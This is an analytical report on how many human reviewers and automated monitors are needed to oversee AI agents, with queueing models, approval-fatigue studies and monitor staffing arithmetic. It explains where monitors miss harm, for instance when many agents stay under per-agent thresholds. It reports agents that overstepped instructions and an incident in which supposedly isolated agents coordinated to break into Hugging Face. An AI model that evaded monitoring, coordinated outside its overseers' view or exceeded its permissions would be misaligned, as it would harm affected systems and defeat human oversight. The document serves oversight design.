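If the evaluation workload doubled every four months, it would grow eightfold during a year spent recruiting and training a new hire. The four-month figure is illustrative. No published series shows how quickly this workload doubles, and faster progress in models does not necessarily increase evaluation hours at the same rate.

The table shows how different doubling times would affect a team that starts at a utilisation of 0.8. One column assumes that the team grows by 29% a year, as safety research did from 2018 to 2025. The other assumes that it grows as fast as Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator that went from eight employees to about 30 in 2026.

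| Load doubles every | Load after a year | Utilisation if staff grow by 29% | Utilisation if staff grow from 8 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 times | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| 6 months | 4 times | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| 12 months | 2 times | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 24 months | 1.4 times | 0.9 | 0.3 |

With a four-month doubling time, even the fastest hiring leaves the team far behind. Each person would need to complete twice as much work just to bring utilisation down to 0.85. AI tools might make that possible, since developers already use models to run experiments, monitor other models and help design tests. But people then have to find the tools' mistakes, and Greenblatt's experience suggests this can take considerable time.

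If the workload takes a year or more to double, good hiring could keep up. Developers could find out how fast it is growing by recording the hours spent on each model, training run and incident for a few months. Until they know, they can base launch dates on how much testing their current staff can finish, and delay a launch when an incident takes staff away from testing.

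## Assigning human attention to the work of AI agents

Testing before release covers only part of what an AI model will do, so someone also has to monitor it in use. This matters most for AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking many actions, such as running commands or editing files. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, note that this oversight falls almost entirely on the agents' users, who also have their own work to do.

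Agents multiply the load because one person can start many of them in minutes, and each acts faster than anyone can follow. Suppose a programmer starts ten agents that each run a command every six seconds. Together they run 6,000 commands an hour. Someone who needs ten seconds to understand a command can check 360 an hour, or 6% of them, so checking them all would take 17 people. The load on the invented inspectorate takes about seven years to double at 10% growth a year, while a user can multiply the load from agents by ten within hours.

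### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers have a simple formula for this, which Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call fan-out:

agents per person = unattended running time ÷ time per check + 1

Unattended running time is how long an agent can work usefully before it needs a person's attention. If that time is 20 minutes and each check takes five minutes, one person can supervise 20/5 + 1 = 5 agents. While one agent runs, the person checks the other four and returns to the first just as it needs attention.

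With five agents the person is busy every minute, so the formula works only if the agents finish in strict rotation. In practice, two may finish at once while the person is checking a third. The table uses a standard queueing model, originally developed for machines that share one repairer. It assumes that running times vary randomly around 20 minutes and checking times around five, and that each agent, once finished, waits for the person to check its work.

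| Agents | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait before a check | Agents running at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 2 minutes | 2.2 |
| 4 | 69% | 4 minutes | 2.8 |
| 5 | 80% | 6 minutes | 3.2 |
| 10 | 99% | 25 minutes | 4.0 |

Ten agents get only about a quarter more done than five, and each spends longer waiting for the person overseeing them than working. If the agents carry on without waiting, the person falls behind and reviews a smaller share of their work.

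The formula also leaves out the time a person needs to notice that an agent has stopped and to remember what it was doing. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) adds these delays to the time per check. In the example, an extra five minutes per check reduces the number of agents from five to three (20/10 + 1). In a simulation where one person supervised four drones, the correction lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mainly because operators did not realise that a drone needed attention. Capacity fell by 36% even in a highly automated version that involved the operator only for exceptions. The paper also cites studies in which operators did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the table, that limit allows four agents.

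In contrast, *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reports another simulation, in which the largest workable team is always at least as big as the formula predicts. This is plausible when waiting only causes delay, as it did for the robots in that study, which were surveying an area, because an extra robot can use time when the operator would otherwise be idle. The finding is a poor guide when an agent might be doing damage while it waits for someone to look.

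Researchers still use versions of the formula. In *Reverse to Advance* (2026), an operator had to step in for 42 seconds during a robot's 1,365-second run, so ten such robots would take up 31% of the operator's time. The paper warns that such averages do not limit how many alerts can arrive at once. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists a similar risk of using many agents together, that oversight saturates faster than people can intervene.

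AI agents pose a further problem because an agent that runs for longer usually leaves more to check. If an agent can work alone for two hours instead of 20 minutes, the formula seems to allow 25 agents per person with five-minute checks (120/5 + 1). But if the agent also produces six times as much work and each check takes 30 minutes, the limit is still five agents (120/30 + 1). Olsen and Goodrich made a related point about robots, whose greater autonomy may not save attention if they take more effort to instruct. An organisation should therefore remeasure the time per check whenever it gives agents longer tasks.

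### What people catch when they approve commands

Many agents ask their user for permission before they do anything risky. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has worked this way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the requests. That figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%.

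To test how closely people read the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ever ran. Anthropic then compared the testers with its classifier, an AI model that judges each command before the agent can run it.

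| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. In this test, having a person approve every command as well as running the classifier would have raised detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

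People caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The experiments on fatigue and rare targets described earlier would predict such a decline. But the testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who read least, which could explain some of it.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have read less carefully than programmers whose own files are at risk. The rate in real work could therefore be higher than 13.6%. But the early rate of 17% is also poor, and fatigue can hardly explain it.

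Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code. It published the study in the article announcing that the classifier would replace permission requests by default for most individual and team subscribers. The article says business customers who use the classifier produce about 25% more code changes. It gives no false-alarm rate for this test, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, does give a false-alarm rate, but from real use rather than this test. In 10,000 actions by Anthropic employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

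Many users had already turned off permission requests. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them. Anyone assessing this kind of oversight should therefore measure how many actions reach a person, as well as how many dangerous ones that person catches.

### Reviewing finished work

A reviewer can at least see a dangerous command in the request. The fault in an agent's finished code may be something the code fails to do, which the reviewer has to think of looking for. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people each to complete six short programming tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic tests did not reveal. The instructions warned that these tests covered only basic functions.

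Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden defects for which the study recorded an outcome. In 34 (79%) of the 43 misses, they still rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at four or five out of five.

In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did more than run the required tests, but these extra checks produced evidence of the defect in only 35. For example, one program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Participants recognised the defect in 30 of the 35 cases where they had such evidence, so their main difficulty was choosing what to test.

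Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it. If each agent runs unattended for 20 minutes, one person could supervise 4.4 agents at 5.8 minutes per task but only 2.9 at 10.8 minutes. The difference in time overstates how much longer careful checking takes, since someone who finds a defect also has to fix it.

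A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed openly, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so this is at most weak evidence. The overall rate of 39% also depends heavily on the tasks, since detection ranged from 8% for one task to 75% for another. Skill probably matters too. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and the six beginners fixed 17%, though both groups were small.

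#### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to code review at a mid-sized software firm when its chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before the company accepts them.

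| | Before or early in the rollout | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share reviewed by software | 19% | 84% |
| Share accepted | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of human reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. That understates the extra work, because the median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61. The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. Because the total also tripled, the number without human review rose about ninefold.

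The company reversed about the same share of accepted changes as before. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and it may mean that reviewers had not been finding much in the reviews the company gave up. But many defects never lead to a reversal, and those that do may take months to appear. The company also accepted many more changes than before, so the same share means more reversals. The study covers one company that was unusually keen on AI, and developers chose when to start using it.

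Evidence from other projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific users may account for it. The review rate fell below 30% for those the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests written jointly by people and AI closed without an explicit review.

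By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than pull requests from people. Reviewers may be taking more care with the agents' work. But at the company that He and colleagues studied, software wrote about half of all review comments, so comment counts should separate human comments from those written by software.

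### How often to ask a person

If each request makes a reviewer less attentive to the next, asking about every action could let more harm through than asking about only some. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explores this with a simulation. An AI model scores how risky each action looks, and the system sends actions that score above a threshold to a reviewer. At first, the reviewer catches every dangerous action. After a set number of reviews, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further review, until it reaches 20%.

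| Reviews before the reviewer tires | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan, an independent researcher, assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, and labelled the 125 actions alone. The simulation therefore shows that the effect follows from a plausible assumption about fatigue, but not how large the effect is in practice.

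The shares in the second column are also a poor target for real systems, because 83 of the 125 actions were dangerous. Suppose instead that only ten of 1,000 actions are dangerous, and the 50 that the model ranks as most suspicious include eight of them. A reviewer who can check 50 actions and sees only those would catch all eight. Turan's fatigue curve implies that the same reviewer would catch between two and three if shown all 1,000 in random order. Sending 5% of the actions is then much safer than sending them all, provided the model's ranking is good.

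### Staffing an AI monitor

Large organisations can have software check every action and send only the suspicious ones to a team of reviewers. Suppose a company's agents perform a million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. The software catches 89% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions flagged | 100 × 0.89 | 89 |
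| Harmless actions flagged | 999,900 × 0.005 | 5,000 |
| Total flags | 89 + 5,000 | about 5,090 |
| Share of flags that are real | 89 ÷ 5,090 | 1.7% |
| Hours of review at three minutes a flag | 5,090 × 3 ÷ 60 | 254 |
| Reviewers needed at six hours a day each | 254 ÷ 6 | 43 |

The company needs these 43 people on duty each day. If agents also run at weekends, it must employ about 80 to 90, going by the multipliers for air traffic controllers. Checking every action without a monitor would take over 8,000 reviewers a day, so the monitor saves a lot of work even though more than 98% of its flags are false.

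The number of reviewers needed depends mainly on false alarms, as it did for the earlier report-reading tool. The next table holds detection at 89% and varies the false-alarm rate.

| Harmless actions flagged | Flags per day | Share that are real | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,089 | 8% | 10 |
| 0.4% | 4,089 | 2% | 35 |
| 0.5% | 5,089 | 1.7% | 43 |
| 8.5% | 85,081 | 0.1% | 710 |

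The rates of 0.4% and 8.5% come from Anthropic's two-stage classifier. A fast filter flags 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower check of the flagged actions reduces that to 0.4%. But the second check also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% in a set of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. An organisation that tunes a monitor to save reviewers' time should find out how many more harmful actions the monitor will miss as a result.

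Reviewers make mistakes too. If they recognise 80% of the flagged harmful actions, they stop 71 of the 100, and the other 29 get through. They may recognise fewer than 80%, because people tend to miss rare targets and 59 of every 60 flags are false.

Harmful actions that the monitor misses are hard to find. In the example, the million actions include 11 harmful ones that it did not flag, or about one in 90,000. A team that checked 1,000 unflagged actions a day at random would need eight more people and would find a missed one about every three months. Planting known harmful actions is a much faster way to estimate the miss rate. With 300 of them, an estimate of 11% would be accurate to within about four percentage points, though planted actions may be easier or harder to detect than real ones.

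#### Letting the agent try again

A company needs fewer reviewers if a person does not have to examine every flag. When Anthropic's classifier blocks an action, it returns an instruction to the agent to find a safer way. Claude Code prompts the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A false alarm then usually leads to a second attempt by the agent instead of taking three minutes of someone's time.

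The disadvantage is that nobody may learn what the agent tried to do. If an agent tries to delete a database, is blocked, and then continues harmlessly, the final result looks fine, but the attempt is a warning about the next session. Reviewers could examine every blocked action that would have been serious and a random sample of the rest. If they looked at 10% of the flags in the main example, the company would need five reviewers instead of 43.

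### What the attack on Hugging Face showed about coverage

A monitor that examines each action separately may miss harm that comes from many agents acting together. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged messages and files. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents only after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

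Outside investigators later analysed records of what the agents did. Such records provide coverage only if somebody or something checks them in time.

The incident also suggests that monitoring should cover tests and training runs as well as the products that customers use. Tests of hacking skills are particularly hard to monitor because the agents are meant to attack something. A monitor has to know which targets are allowed, since the same command may be harmless against a practice server and a crime against a real one.

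Limits on individual agents might not have revealed the coordination. If a monitor raises an alarm when an agent sends more than 100 messages a day, a thousand agents could send 50 each, or 50,000 in total, without triggering it. An organisation with many agents should therefore also monitor totals, such as the number of agents contacting the same outside address, and give someone the authority to stop the whole group.

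### How far to rely on automated review

The main argument for automated review is that people cannot read everything, and they read poorly when they try. Software can check an action before it happens, at any hour, without tiring. In Anthropic's test, it caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as people did.

The company also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier, the agent took at least one seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. This comparison is weaker evidence than the test because users chose which mode to work in and an AI model graded the harm.

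Research on failed tasks suggests that a separate checker could also catch ordinary mistakes. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An independent AI judge that read the record might have acted on that evidence. However, the study used an AI model to label the runs, and because it included only failures, it can't show how often such a judge would wrongly flag successful work.

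Organisations have good reasons not to rely on automated review alone. Much of the evidence for it comes from a company that sells it, and Anthropic's miss rate of 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work has not necessarily agreed to permanent deletion. Anthropic itself says the classifier should not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

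A monitor can also share the agent's blind spots, especially if both use similar models. As with the inspectors and their tool earlier, a second check adds little if it misses the same faults as the first. To reduce one such risk, Anthropic's classifier is not given the agent's explanations of its actions, so those explanations cannot influence what it approves. This does not help if both models misunderstand the user's request in the same way.

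Over time, people may also become less able to step in when the software fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of automation erodes the skills and attention that oversight requires. Their work is a position paper, and much of the research it cites concerns other kinds of automation, so how quickly this happens to people who supervise agents is uncertain. An organisation could find out by having its reviewers judge a sample of cases every few months without the monitor's help.

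#### Where a person's time does most good

People seem to pay more attention to a few important decisions than to many small ones. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans an agent proposes, compared with 3% of its individual requests. The 39% figure suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't measure how many dangers they catch, because rejected plans are often merely inconvenient or unclear. Once a user approves a plan, software can check whether the agent's actions stay within it.

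Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they oversee agents by setting limits beforehand, planning the task with the agent, watching it run and reviewing the result. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, the mistake that *Looks Fine to Me* was designed to expose. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, so practices elsewhere may differ.

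| Work by the agent | Automated check | Human check |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for a long task | Compare later actions with the plan | Approve it before the agent starts |
| Changes that are easy to undo | Check them as they happen | Review a random sample |
| Actions that are hard to undo or affect other people | Block them until someone decides | Approve each one, with time to investigate |
| Finished work | Run the standard tests | Test a requirement that they do not cover |

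An organisation also has to decide how many agents to run. A reviewer who has two hours a day and needs 11 minutes to check a piece of work properly can check about 11 pieces. If the agents produce 30, the organisation should record the other 19 as either backlog or unchecked work. If that leaves too much work unchecked for the risk involved, it can run fewer agents the next day, which is easier than hiring another reviewer.
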